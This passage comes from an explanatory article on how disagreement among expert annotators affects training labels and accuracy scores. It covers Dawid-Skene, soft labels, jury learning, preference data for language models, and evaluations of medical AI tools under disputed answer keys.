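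Some developers drop disputed cases instead. If they required two-thirds of raters to agree, this slide would be excluded at 60%. The classifier would then learn only from easier slides, although a hospital would still expect it to label the hard ones. Hockerts, Stewart and colleagues (2026), in *Camera trap classification with deep learning under ground truth uncertainty*, tested such cut-offs on photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in Kenya and Tanzania, where volunteers had named the animals. They trained classifiers on images with at least 66%, 90% or 100% agreement and tested them against an expert's labels. Including the more disputed images raised accuracy, especially on images that volunteers found hard. Every training set had 700 images per species, so the gain did not come simply from more data. However, including disputed images did not help when the researchers trained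 a classifier on the Tanzanian images and then adapted it to the Kenyan ones.

Adjudication means settling a disputed label by discussion or by a further expert's decision. Kraus and Kroll (2025) describe both in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*. Discussion can reveal a mistake or a feature that someone missed. If five pathologists disagree and a sixth decides alone, the sixth adds only one more opinion, but it overrides the other five. For example, if two of the five said benign and the sixth agrees with them, the opinions are split three to three, but the dataset records only "benign". That is reasonable if the sixth pathologist is much better than the others, which the method assumes.

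An official label can contradict every annotator. *Learning from Disagreement* (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2021) shows a photograph from a public image collection that is officially labelled "street", although all its annotators chose "inside city". Both labels are acceptable, but a classifier that answered "inside city" would be marked wrong.

### The Dawid-Skene model

Majority vote gives A's opinion the same weight as D's, even if D is far more accurate. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each rater's error rates when nobody knows the correct labels. Their model assumes that every slide has one true label and that each rater has a fixed chance of making each kind of mistake. It also assumes that the raters' answers are independent given the true label, so once that label is known, knowing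 A's answer doesn't help predict B's. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) identifies this independence as the key assumption.

If the error rates were known, the rest would be ordinary probability. Suppose A, B and C are each right 70% of the time and D and E are each right 95% of the time, whatever the true label is. Suppose also that the slide was equally likely to be atypia or benign before anyone read it. The chance of getting these five answers is then:

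- if the slide is atypia (A, B and C right, D and E wrong): 0.7³ × 0.05² = 0.00086
- if the slide is benign (A, B and C wrong, D and E right): 0.3³ × 0.95² = 0.02437

The probability of atypia is 0.00086 / (0.00086 + 0.02437), or about 3%. Two reliable pathologists have overturned the majority.

In practice the error rates are unknown too, so the algorithm alternates between estimating the labels and estimating the error rates. *DAiSEE* (2016), a collection of video clips labelled for how bored or engaged the viewer looks, used the method and sets it out in steps much like these:

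1. Start with a rough estimate for every slide, such as the share of votes. Here that is 60% atypia.
2. Treat those estimates as correct and work out each rater's error rates from them.
3. Use the error rates to recalculate the probabilities for every slide, as in the calculation above.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

In step 2, an uncertain slide counts partly as atypia and partly as benign. Once the slide's probability of atypia is 3%, A's answer of "atypia" counts as 0.03 of a correct call and 0.97 of a false alarm. To get A's false-alarm rate, the program adds up the probabilities of "benign" for the slides A called atypia, then divides by the sum of the "benign" probabilities for all the slides A read. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives the general formulas and recommends the method where raters are likely to have different systematic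 biases.

The model gives each person a separate error rate for each true label, which is more useful than a single accuracy score. Take a pathologist who catches 95% of atypia but also calls 40% of benign slides atypia. An "atypia" label from this pathologist multiplies the odds of atypia by only 0.95 / 0.40, or about 2.4, while a "benign" label multiplies the odds of benign by 0.60 / 0.05, or 12. The model can therefore correct for some of the differences in experts' thresholds for calling a case positive.

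These corrections can make labels much more accurate. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports a simulation with 1,500 items and twelve raters: five good, five mediocre and two who were wrong more often than right. Each item received three, five or seven votes. The Dawid-Skene algorithm recovered the true label six to seven percentage points more often than majority vote did. Its lead grew to about nine to eleven points when raters missed positives more often than they raised false alarms, and shrank to about three points without the two bad raters. Simply weighting each rater by how often they matched the consensus barely improved on majority vote. With three votes per item, the consensus was itself wrong about a fifth of the time, so it was a poor guide to which raters were reliable.

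The researchers designed that simulation so that every item had a true label and the raters erred independently. When five pathologists look at a borderline slide, the slide may have no true label, and their errors may not be independent.

### Mistaking agreement for accuracy

Without known correct labels, the algorithm can estimate accuracy only from the pattern of agreement. Suppose the raters err independently, with D and E each right 95% of the time and A and B each right 70% of the time. D and E then agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of slides, A and B on 58%, and A and D on 68%. The algorithm works backwards from rates like these to the 95% and the 70%. But D and E could agree just as often if they shared a mistaken criterion, and the algorithm cannot distinguish the two explanations from the votes alone.

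The same problem can cause the algorithm to overrule a minority that is right. Suppose the five pathologists read 1,000 slides. All five call 450 of them atypia and another 450 benign. The remaining 100 show a borderline pattern that A, B and C always call atypia and D and E always call benign. The algorithm initially gives each of these slides a 60% probability of atypia. The probability rises to 96% after one round and practically 100% after another. A, B and C now appear perfect, and D and E appear to miss 18% of all atypia (100 slides out of 550). The result would be the same if D and E were right about all 100 slides, because the votes would not change.

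The votes in the earlier calculation fit equally well if the raters are usually wrong. If A, B and C are right only 30% of the time and D and E only 5%, the same votes give a 97% probability of atypia. Ruling out this solution requires an assumption from outside the votes. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) describes software that starts from a weak assumption that raters choose the correct label about 60% of the time. That seems fair for trained pathologists, but the assumption comes from the person running the analysis, and the votes cannot confirm it.

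*A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) calls the Dawid-Skene approach "a popularity contest for labels". That is a little harsh, since two consistent raters can outvote three erratic ones, but it is fair where whole groups of raters differ systematically, as with the 100 borderline slides.

In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) tested Dawid-Skene and similar models on simulated annotators, 80% from a majority group and 20% from a minority. The two groups held different views on some items, and any annotator might occasionally answer at random. As the groups came to differ on more items, these models kept recovering the majority's view but increasingly lost the minority's. The researchers' own model, also called NUTMEG, assumes one true label per group instead of one per item. It recovered both views fairly well, and its estimates of each annotator's carefulness correlated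 with the real values at 0.81, compared with 0.58 for a close relative of Dawid-Skene. A developer using the older model might conclude that the minority annotators were careless and stop hiring them.

NUTMEG requires data on which group each annotator belongs to and enough votes from each group. When the minority made up 30% of annotators, five votes per item were enough for 92% accuracy on the minority's views, but at 10%, even fifteen were too few. It isn't obvious how to group pathologists. Where they trained might matter more than their age or sex, but few datasets record it.

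### Soft labels

Developers can also keep the split. A soft label records proportions, so the slide goes into the training set as 0.6 atypia and 0.4 benign. To see what the classifier learns from this, let q be the probability it gives to atypia. The usual measure of error in training is cross-entropy loss, which for this slide is:

loss = −0.6 × ln(q) − 0.4 × ln(1 − q)

The training program adjusts the classifier to make the loss smaller. The slope of this formula is −0.6/q + 0.4/(1 − q), which is zero when q = 0.6 and at no other value. The loss is therefore lowest when the classifier predicts exactly 60% atypia. A majority-vote label replaces the 0.6 with 1 and the 0.4 with 0, leaving −ln(q), which keeps falling as q approaches 1:

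| Predicted probability of atypia | Loss with soft label (0.6 / 0.4) | Loss with majority label (atypia) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.11 |
| 0.99 | 1.85 | 0.01 |

A classifier that is 99% sure a disputed slide shows atypia does very well on the majority label and very badly on the soft one. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues for soft labels mainly because single labels force a model into false confidence about ambiguous cases. In practice, a classifier also learns from similar slides, some with the opposite majority label, so its confidence may stop short of 99%, but it will still tend to be too high. If 60% of all pathologists would call slides like this atypia, panels of five would have a majority for atypia 68% of the time, and larger panels would push that figure towards 100%.

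Developers can get the same effect by entering the slide five times, labeled atypia three times and benign twice. The total loss is then five times the soft-label loss, so it is still lowest when the predicted probability of atypia is 0.6.

Using soft labels means assuming that the raters are a fair sample of the people whose judgement matters and that their votes deserve equal weight. With only five raters, a three-to-two split is compatible with anything from about 15% to 95% of all pathologists calling the slide atypia. Soft labels also discard who voted which way, so the classifier would learn the same thing whether the 0.4 came from the panel's two breast specialists or its two trainees.

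There is good evidence for soft labels, but their benefit depends on the dataset. Uma and colleagues compared many training methods on language and image datasets. Where each item had many judgements from good annotators, soft labels beat official single labels, even when the researchers scored the models against the single labels. On the other datasets, a mixture of official and soft labels usually gave the best accuracy. They also cite a 2015 comparison in which soft labels brought no gain. Experts are expensive, and Uma and colleagues note that projects using them typically collect only two or three opinions per item, so medical datasets will often have too few judgements to expect the same benefit from soft labels alone.

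Some of the reported gains may have come simply from correcting mistakes, because collecting several new opinions often replaces a wrong label with a better one. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, separated the two effects. They collected about six new opinions per image on handwritten digits and on artificial images that blend two digits. They then trained three small networks on the original labels, on the new majority labels and on soft labels. The new majority differed from the original label on about 3% of the handwritten digits and 33% of the blended ones. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, across the three networks:

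| Images | Gain from corrected labels | Further gain from soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten, annotators unanimous | −0.9 to +0.6 | +1.2 to +1.9 |
| Handwritten, annotators split | −0.4 to +1.7 | +0.9 to +4.9 |
| Blended, annotators unanimous | +9.0 to +14.8 | +4.0 to +7.1 |
| Blended, annotators split | +0.7 to +4.4 | +4.4 to +6.3 |

Soft labels therefore helped in their own right, although many of the gains on handwritten digits were small compared with the variation between training runs. The larger benefit was that the networks' confidence better matched how the annotators were split. On the disputed handwritten digits, the gap between the best network's probabilities and the share of annotators who chose each label fell from 1.66 to 0.67, where 0 is a perfect match. Pavlovic and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to medical images, where ambiguity has other sources.

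A program trained to match the proportions of people's answers can be expected to match them. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) argues that measures of this kind show whether a model reproduces the spread of human answers, not whether it makes good decisions. A classifier that reports 60% atypia for the slide has described the disagreement accurately, but somebody still has to decide whether the patient needs another biopsy.

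MBZUAI's *When disagreement becomes a signal for AI models* (2026) summarises a comparison of fourteen training methods on six datasets, including one of requests for legal help that practising lawyers had sorted by area of law. Two simple methods, training on soft labels and entering each person's label separately, generally did better than training objectives that the researchers had designed specifically for disagreement.

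### Predicting each rater, and choosing a jury

A classifier can also learn to predict each rater's label separately. In the versions Xu and Jurgens describe, one shared network turns the slide into a list of numbers, and a small prediction unit for each rater turns those numbers into a label. For the example slide, the classifier might predict an 80% chance that A would say atypia, 70% for B, 65% for C, 30% for D and 15% for E. When thousands of people have each labelled only a few items, developers usually give each person a short numerical profile instead, and a single unit combines the profile with the item to predict their label.

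This method keeps all the information in the original votes, but it assumes that each rater has stable habits and has labelled enough cases to reveal them. Stable habits are doubtful for atypia, because pathologists who reread such slides repeated their own diagnosis only about half the time.

Keeping every rater's labels can also make a model's predictions worse. Using real annotations of politeness and offensiveness, Ivey and colleagues measured how well each model predicted the spread of answers from annotators whose labels were not in its training data. For politeness, a model with a separate prediction unit for every annotator generally did worse than models trained on combined labels, and even majority vote often did better. NUTMEG's labels for each group worked best. For offensiveness, the methods did not differ significantly. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the results MBZUAI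 reports, where the separate labels all trained one shared prediction. A unit that learns from a single annotator has little data and will learn that person's mistakes along with their opinions.

Once a system predicts five different answers, someone has to decide how to combine them. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the designer decide by describing a jury, for example twelve people, half of them women. The program draws many juries from the annotators who fit the description and predicts how each juror would label a new comment. It averages the predictions within each jury, then reports the median of those averages. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the result.

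For the example slide, a jury of D, E and any one of the others would say benign, while a jury of A, B and C would say atypia, so the label depends on which jury the designer chooses. Gordon and colleagues argue that ordinary training involves a similar choice that goes unnoticed, since a model that minimises its average error will lean towards the largest group of annotators.

In a test of the method, 18 moderators of online communities each designed a jury to judge toxic comments. Compared with the annotators in a large existing dataset, the juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white members and 31.5 times the share of non-binary members. Using these juries instead changed 14% of the classifications. The system's predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by an average of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a standard classifier.

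The 14% measures how much the choice of jury matters. It does not show that the changed labels were better, which would be hard to test by experiment when the dispute is about values. The jurors' votes were also predictions, because the real annotators never saw the comments in question. In content moderation, it makes sense to put the people harassment mostly targets on the jury. A patient having a biopsy presumably wants the pathologists who are most often right, but without an outside check the hospital may not know who they are.

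### What a dataset can lose for good

Developers who store all five pathologists' labels can try each of these methods and switch later. If they store only "atypia", they can't recover the three-to-two split.

The mushroom dataset from the first section shows how this happens. According to UCI's *Mushroom* (1987), the page that distributes it, the data describe 8,124 hypothetical specimens from 23 species. The field guide had three classes for them, but the compilers recorded unknown edibility as poisonous, so the label column holds only "e" or "p".

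A classifier trained on the data learns to give the same answer for mushrooms known to be poisonous and mushrooms whose safety nobody has established. It cannot learn to classify a mushroom as of unknown edibility, because no example carries that label. More data of the same kind or a better algorithm would not help, but a third label in the class column would have avoided the problem. Högberg and colleagues observe that nobody knows how many of the papers that used the dataset would have reached different conclusions with all three classes.

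### Preference data for language models

Developers of language models collapse disagreement in much the same way. After a model has learned from a large body of text, they usually train it further on people's preferences. An annotator sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which scores any answer, and then adjust the language model to produce answers that score highly.

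The usual reward model turns the difference between two scores into a probability that people will prefer the first answer:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−difference))

If three out of five annotators prefer the first answer, a difference of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, between the two answers' scores reproduces the split. If the dataset records only that the first answer won, the narrow preference has the same label as a unanimous one, and the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, as it does for the slide with a majority label.

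Xu, Santosh and Plank (2026), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, point out that most large public preference datasets have either one annotator per example or a single combined label. They cite a study of two datasets that keep several opinions per example. Annotators disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and the study attributed fewer than a quarter of those disagreements to pure error. In one example, two annotators preferred different answers to the question of whether a language model would need a body to be sentient. One answer was no, and the other was that the matter is still open. A reward model trained on either choice alone would learn that one of these styles is simply better.

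The paper makes four proposals:

- **Choose annotators as a survey would.** Developers should define the population they want to represent, recruit from each part of it and publish who the annotators were.
- **Release each annotator's choices.** The dataset HelpSteer2 at first gave only the average of five scores, and its developers later added the individual ones. An average of 3 could mean five people who all gave a 3, or two who gave a 1, one who gave a 3 and two who gave a 5.
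- **Collect several kinds of feedback.** Ratings and written comments can show how strongly someone prefers an answer, and why. A forced choice between two answers shows neither, and tends to favour the more assertive one.
- **Keep the disagreement in the reasoning when there can be only one decision.** A court issues a single binding ruling but publishes the dissenting opinions with it, and an AI system could report the arguments against its own answer in the same way.

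The last proposal suits a hospital best, because a patient needs one diagnosis. Her doctor would learn more from a report that gave "atypia" along with the minority's reasons for "benign" than from either label alone.

Xu, Santosh and Plank argue that preserving differences in human values is an end in itself (*Selbstzweck* in German), so developers should do it even where it does not improve a model's performance. They accept that this will cost more. Their position paper reports no experiments, and its argument is easier to accept for questions about taste or politics than for a biopsy.

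### Whether keeping every view also keeps error and bias

Some labels are wrong because annotators misread instructions, click the wrong button or rush when each task pays the same. Other labels reflect prejudice. Ivey and colleagues cite research in which conservative annotators were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic, and a soft label would build that tendency into the classifier in proportion to their numbers. Kraus and Kroll object that keeping every label fails to account for the noise that labelling data always contain.

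One reply is that majority vote does not remove bias either. If most of the annotators share a prejudice, the majority label reflects it and discards the dissenting votes that could reveal it. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) adds that people confuse two meanings of "bias". When the group's average is treated as the truth, a rater is statistically biased if their answers are typically far from that average. In ordinary speech, "biased" means prejudiced. An annotator from the community that a comment attacks may be far from the average because they understand the comment better, in which case the average is the prejudiced answer.

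This shows that an unusual label need not be an error, but it gives no way to tell which ones are. In *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) proposed the term "human label variation" for legitimate differences, as opposed to mistakes, but applying that distinction to a particular vote is much harder than naming it.

Kraus and Kroll argue that whether developers should keep disagreement between annotators depends on the task. Developers should remove it when there is one right answer, as in counting how often a name appears in a document, but keep it when annotators draw on their own experience, as in judging whether a text is sexist. Some tasks fall between the two because guidelines can define them well but not completely, and reading biopsies is probably one of them. For these tasks, Kraus and Kroll advise training the annotators and running a small pilot, then checking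 whether the disputes come from unclear instructions or real differences of judgement.

More detailed instructions can lead annotators to agree on labels that most people would reject. According to Kraus and Kroll, researchers at UCLA wrote such strict rules for rating violence on television that their annotators agreed very well. But the rules put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have done.

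Fleisig and colleagues regard controlling label quality without discarding disagreement as a serious unsolved problem, and list some partial solutions. Developers can mix in cases so clear that no competent person would disagree about them, and exclude annotators who get those wrong. They can also check how long people spend on each case. For pathologists, a few slides that are plainly benign or plainly cancerous would identify someone who was not looking, without penalising anyone for an unusual view of atypia.

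Asking pathologists to explain their labels also helps. If D called the slide benign because of a smudge on the scan, the developers can correct the label, but if D thinks the cells are too evenly arranged for atypia, the vote should stand. Xu, Santosh and Plank report that written reasons put a disagreement in context but do not always show whether it was a mistake. Writing them also takes up pathologists' time.

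## What an accuracy score means when the answer key is disputed

Suppose the slide that split five pathologists three to two goes into the test set, labelled "atypia". A classifier that answers "benign" would be marked wrong, and so would a sixth pathologist who agreed with the minority. The score therefore depends on how much experts agree about the test cases as well as on how good the classifier is. A score of 70% could be poor on one test set and about what a good expert would get on another.

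### The score an expert should expect

In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) treat an expert's answers on such a test as a series of coin tosses. For each case, they calculate the agreement share, the fraction of the reference experts who chose the most common label, which is 0.6 for the example slide. They assume that the answer key is the majority label, that the label for one case does not influence the label for another, and that a further expert labels cases as similarly trained peers do. Under these assumptions, a sixth pathologist has a 60% chance of matching the answer key on the example slide.

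If all N cases in a test have the same agreement share p, the model gives:

- expected accuracy = p
- standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / N)
- probability of at least r correct answers = the sum, for k from r to N, of C(N, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(N − k)

C(N, k) is the number of ways to pick k cases out of N. With 100 cases and an agreement share of 0.6, an expert would get about 60 right, give or take 5. The chance of getting 80 or more right is about 0.002%, so a hospital that required 80% on this test would reject almost every qualified pathologist. With an agreement share of 0.9, the chance is 99%.

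Small tests are much less reliable. On ten cases with an agreement share of 0.6, an expert has a 17% chance of getting at least eight right. Someone tossing a coin would get half right on average, so as the agreement share falls towards 0.5, an expert's score becomes indistinguishable from a guesser's.

Most test sets mix easy and disputed cases, and the expected score is then the average of the agreement shares. If the reference experts are unanimous on 70% of the cases and split three to two on the other 30%, a further expert should expect:

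0.7 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.88

The expert may have made no mistakes, because all 12 missing points come from siding with the minority of two instead of the majority of three. The score therefore doesn't establish a 12% error rate.

The model treats the votes of a small panel as if they showed how the whole profession would vote. Elangovan and colleagues say that this approximation becomes more accurate as the number of opinions per case grows. With five opinions, it can still be noticeably inaccurate. When 60% of all pathologists would call a slide atypia, 68% of five-person panels would have a majority for it, so a sixth pathologist would match the panel's majority 0.68 × 0.6 + 0.32 × 0.4, or 54%, of the time. Nobody can calculate the agreement share from a test set with only one label per case, and it would be a mistake to assume that it is 1.

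### How a classifier can outscore the experts

Suppose a classifier always predicts the majority label. On the mixed test set it scores 100%, against 88% for the expert. It gains all 12 points on the split cases, where it always matches the majority of three.

Classifiers can have an advantage over individual experts on such a test because developers usually train them on majority or consensus labels. They learn which way the group leans, without any one member's habits or occasional mistakes. The breast biopsy classifier that beat practising pathologists at telling DCIS from atypia had this kind of advantage, because it was trained on diagnoses from the same panel that supplied the answer key, while the pathologists had only their own training.

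A perfect score is unrealistic, because the majority on a small panel depends partly on which pathologists happen to be on it. If 60% of all pathologists would call a slide atypia, even the best possible classifier, which would always answer atypia, would match the majority on only 68% of five-person panels. That is still well above the 54% that a sixth pathologist would match.

The score shows only that the classifier predicts the panel's labels better than a colleague does. Whether it also judges better depends on whether the majority is right. If most of the panel shares a mistaken criterion, the classifier scores higher by reproducing the mistake. The same doubt applies to HealthBench, where a model grader agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other.

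Elangovan and colleagues argue that on cases with an agreement share of 0.6, the expected score for any classifier, human or machine, is 60%. This seems too strong, because a program trained on majority labels can predict the majority label more often than an individual would choose it. They mention a simulation study in which models scored 67% and humans 57%, and reply that differences of this size are unsurprising at such low agreement. Chance may well explain some of these differences, but models that had learned to predict the majority label would also outscore humans.

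### Chest X-rays grouped by agreement

Elangovan and colleagues compared their model with real scores on 500 chest X-rays from CheXpert. Unlike the labels in the large public collection, the answer key for these images came directly from five radiologists, who independently recorded whether each image showed each of nine findings. The scores came from three other radiologists and four general-purpose AI models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3, Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5.1). Newer models have since replaced all four.

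The three radiologists scored roughly as the coin-toss model predicts. Averaged over the findings, they were right 63% of the time when the reference panel had split three to two, and 95% of the time when it was unanimous.

The models' results varied by finding. The table shows the scores for "support devices", meaning tubes, pacemakers and similar hardware:

| Reference panel's vote | Images | Radiologists' accuracy | Gemini 3's accuracy | Radiologists' F1 | Gemini 3's F1 |
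|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 345 | 98% | 72% | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| 4 to 1 | 105 | 90% | 77% | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| 3 to 2 | 50 | 67% | 62% | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| All images | 500 | 93% | 72% | 0.93 | 0.78 |

GPT-5.1 scored within two points of Gemini 3 throughout. F1 is a common alternative to accuracy that gives no credit for correct "no" answers:

F1 = 2 × correct yes / (2 × correct yes + wrong yes + missed yes)

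The radiologists were 26 percentage points more accurate than Gemini 3 on images where the panel was unanimous, but only 5 points more accurate where the panel split three to two. Gemini 3 had a slightly higher F1 score on the split images. That group had only 50 images, so the 5-point difference could easily be chance.

The reversal on F1 has more to do with the formula than with skill. The majority label was "yes" for 29 of the 50 split images, so a program that always answered yes would have an F1 of 0.73, which is also higher than the radiologists' score. Gemini 3's scores imply that it came close to this, answering yes for at least 46 of the 50. It also answered yes too often on the unanimous images, reporting devices in about half of the 187 images in which all five radiologists saw none.

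A pooled score averages over these groups, so it depends on how many cases each group contains. Here the pooled gap in accuracy is (345 × 26 + 105 × 13 + 50 × 5) / 500, or about 21 points. If the counts were reversed, with 50 unanimous images and 345 split ones, the gap between the same radiologists and model would be only about 9 points.

Pooling the images hid more of the gap for cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. Across all 500 images, F1 was 0.68 for the radiologists and 0.66 for Gemini 3. On the 162 images where the panel was unanimous, the radiologists scored 0.70 and Gemini 3 scored 0.35. Only six of those images showed an enlarged heart, so a few different readings could change these scores substantially. Gemini 3's scores correspond to finding four of the six and raising 13 false alarms. Accuracy showed the gap more clearly even across all 500 images, at 81% for the radiologists and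 75% for Gemini 3.

F1 is also hard to compare across findings, because it falls when a finding is rare. If m is the share of cases with a majority for "yes", the coin-toss model gives:

expected F1 = 2mp / (2mp + 1 − p)

An expert who agrees with peers 90% of the time should expect an F1 of 0.90 if half the cases are positive, but only 0.64 if a tenth are. Earlier studies reported expert-level performance on CheXpert based on F1 scores of about 0.60 for a model and 0.62 for radiologists. Elangovan and colleagues argue that similar scores this low are weak evidence of equal skill.

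Disputed cases can also mislead a developer choosing between two models. Gemini 2.5 appeared better than Gemini 3 on the images with split labels, but Gemini 3 was better on those with unanimous labels.

### Uncertain labels in dermatology

The same uncertainty can make a classifier look more accurate than it is. If developers choose one label for each disputed case, a classifier that matches it is scored as fully correct, even though a slightly different panel of experts might have chosen another label. *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) measured this effect for classifiers that identify skin conditions from photographs.

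Dermatologists labelled each case with a ranked list of possible conditions. In the usual method, developers give more weight to conditions that the dermatologists ranked higher, add up the weights, and treat the condition with the highest total as correct. Stutz and colleagues instead treat the dermatologists' answers as a sample. For each case, a statistical model draws many sets of proportions that could plausibly have produced those answers. Different conditions may rank first in different draws, and the classifier gets credit according to how often its answer ranks first.

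The five pathologists voted three to two for atypia on their slide. If every split of opinion in the profession was equally likely beforehand, atypia ranks first in about 66% of the draws after that vote, so a classifier that answers "atypia" gets 0.66 of a mark instead of a full one. After a unanimous vote for atypia, it would get 0.98.

Stutz and colleagues found that a large part of the skin dataset had significantly uncertain labels and that the usual evaluation method severely overstated the classifiers' performance. They contrast this dataset with a popular test set of everyday images, such as cats and cars, each labeled by 50 annotators. Only 178 of its 10,000 images had less than 99% certainty about the top label.

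The corrected score depends on how far the researchers trust the annotators. Someone who trusted the five pathologists more might count each vote three times, and atypia would then rank first in 77% of draws instead of 66%. Stutz and colleagues had no reliable way to set this level of trust, so they calculated scores for a range of values. The scores varied by several percentage points, which matters when developers choose between models. Like the Dawid-Skene model, the method would not detect a mistake that all the dermatologists shared.

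Stutz and colleagues note that disagreement alone rarely shows whether better labelling would reduce the uncertainty or whether the photograph contains too little information.

### The 2021 correction for toxicity classifiers

Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) had already described a similar problem in content moderation in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*. Classifiers of toxic comments were getting nearly perfect scores, but users kept complaining about obvious mistakes. The researchers asked how many individual annotators would agree with a classifier's decisions, rather than how often the classifier matched the majority label.

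Counting raw votes would be unfair to the classifier, because some votes are slips. Gordon and colleagues therefore tried to estimate each person's primary label, the one they would give most often if they could judge the same comment many times from scratch. Suppose someone gives the other label with probability f. Two of their answers to the same comment will then differ with probability r = 2f(1 − f), which means that:

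f = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

The dataset contained about 100,000 repeated judgements, so they could measure r directly. For comments that 55% to 60% of annotators called toxic, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which gives f = 0.176. If six out of ten annotators call such a comment toxic, the corrected share is:

(0.6 − 0.176) / (1 − 2 × 0.176) = 0.65

The correction moves the split from 60–40 to about 65–35, because slips make opinion look more evenly divided than it is. The researchers then scored classifiers against labels drawn from the corrected proportions.

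The results are ROC AUC scores, often shortened to AUC. AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen toxic comment a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. An imaginary classifier that always matched the majority fell from 1.0 to 0.73. A real classifier fell from 0.973 to 0.726, so it was already about as good as the imaginary one. Better training on the majority labels could hardly have helped, because one decision cannot satisfy everyone when people disagree about a comment.

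The correction made little difference on tasks where people mostly agree. The imaginary classifier, for example, was still 99.7% accurate at deciding which meaning of a word a sentence used.

Gordon and colleagues checked their method on 577 comments that some annotators had judged at least three times. The correction moved the AUC about 36% of the way towards the value based on those annotators' most frequent answers, and accuracy about 27%. Because the improvement was only partial, the corrected figures are best read as estimates. They also depend on who the annotators were, since a platform's users may disagree with its decisions more or less often than hired annotators do.

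A year later, many of the same researchers proposed jury learning, which lets a platform choose whose disagreement should count. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023), an international competition, made learning from disagreement a shared task for research teams.

### Five hospital tools that disappointed

Hospitals can discover the weaknesses of an accuracy score by trying a tool themselves. For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf spent eleven months observing a large American hospital as it evaluated five AI tools for radiology. The 23 managers they followed were mostly practising radiologists. All five tools had high reported accuracy, but none met the managers' expectations in the hospital's own trials.

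| Tool | Reported score (AUC or similar) | Source of the original test labels | Labels in the hospital's trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age | 0.989 | Average of three paediatric radiologists | Average of two paediatric radiologists |
| Chest X-ray triage | 0.85 to 0.97, depending on the disease | Four radiologists | Consensus of two chest radiologists |
| Brain tumour outlines | 0.79 to 0.91, depending on the region | One of four experts, checked by a neuroradiologist | One neuroradiologist |
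| Mammograms | 0.93 | Biopsy results | Mostly one radiologist |
| Breast ultrasound | 0.88 | Biopsy or a diagnosis after one year | Mostly one radiologist |

The managers first asked how experienced the original labellers were, and after the trials they began to ask how the labellers had worked. The radiologists whose scores were compared with the mammogram tool's had not looked at patients' earlier images, so that they and the AI would have the same information. Skipping that step in ordinary practice would be malpractice. The ultrasound tool used two cropped images and none of the other clinical information the managers considered important.

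Lebovitz and colleagues distinguish between know-what and know-how. Know-what is an expert's conclusion, such as "malignant", which is what a dataset records. Know-how is how the expert reaches it, by comparing earlier images, ordering another test or asking a colleague. A classifier can match the recorded conclusions without doing any of this. If the experts who supplied those conclusions were not allowed to do it either, the score compares the classifier with doctors who could not use their usual methods.

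This is a good reason to distrust comparisons between a classifier and a doctor who sees only one image, but it is weaker evidence that the tools gave worse answers. A careful process can still lead to a wrong diagnosis, and a classifier might reach the right one by a different method. The paper also describes the trials mainly through the managers' reactions, so it is hard to tell how far each tool fell short.

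The trials also had disputed answer keys. Most relied on one or two local radiologists, and when the bone age tool disagreed with them, a manager wondered whether the hospital's standards simply differed from the developers'. Other failures did not involve expert disagreement. The brain tool's outline of one tumour included half the patient's scalp. Its developers had used clean research images, and the hospital's were messier. Högberg and colleagues cite a similar case in which undocumented processing had made a public set of MRI scans artificially easy, and a model's performance dropped by 47% on newly collected scans.

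Three of the five tools still went forward. The managers accepted errors from the chest tool because it only decided which X-rays a radiologist should read first. They thought the brain tool might improve on their current way of measuring tumours, which one of them called "horrible". They held back on the two breast tools because when a tool and a radiologist disagreed, they could not tell which was wrong, and so could not say what the hospital would gain.

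### Better scores and their limits

Elangovan and colleagues recommend publishing a separate score for each level of agreement when experts do not score highly. Separate scores would have shown the gap on cardiomegaly that the pooled F1 hid. Readers would also need the number of cases in each group, the number of opinions per case and the share of positive labels.

Measuring how far labellers agree requires several labels for every case, which is expensive when the labellers are doctors. Having a third doctor settle a dispute between two does not avoid the expense, because only two of the three then agree. More opinions may not settle the label either. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023) cites research in which the proportion of dissenting annotators usually stayed about the same as more people labelled a case.

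The unanimous cases are also the ones a hospital worries about least. Doing well on them is a useful minimum requirement, since a classifier should not miss what every expert can see. But its score on them is little guide to how it handles borderline atypia, and its score on the borderline slides can't show this either, because the majority label there is too unreliable.

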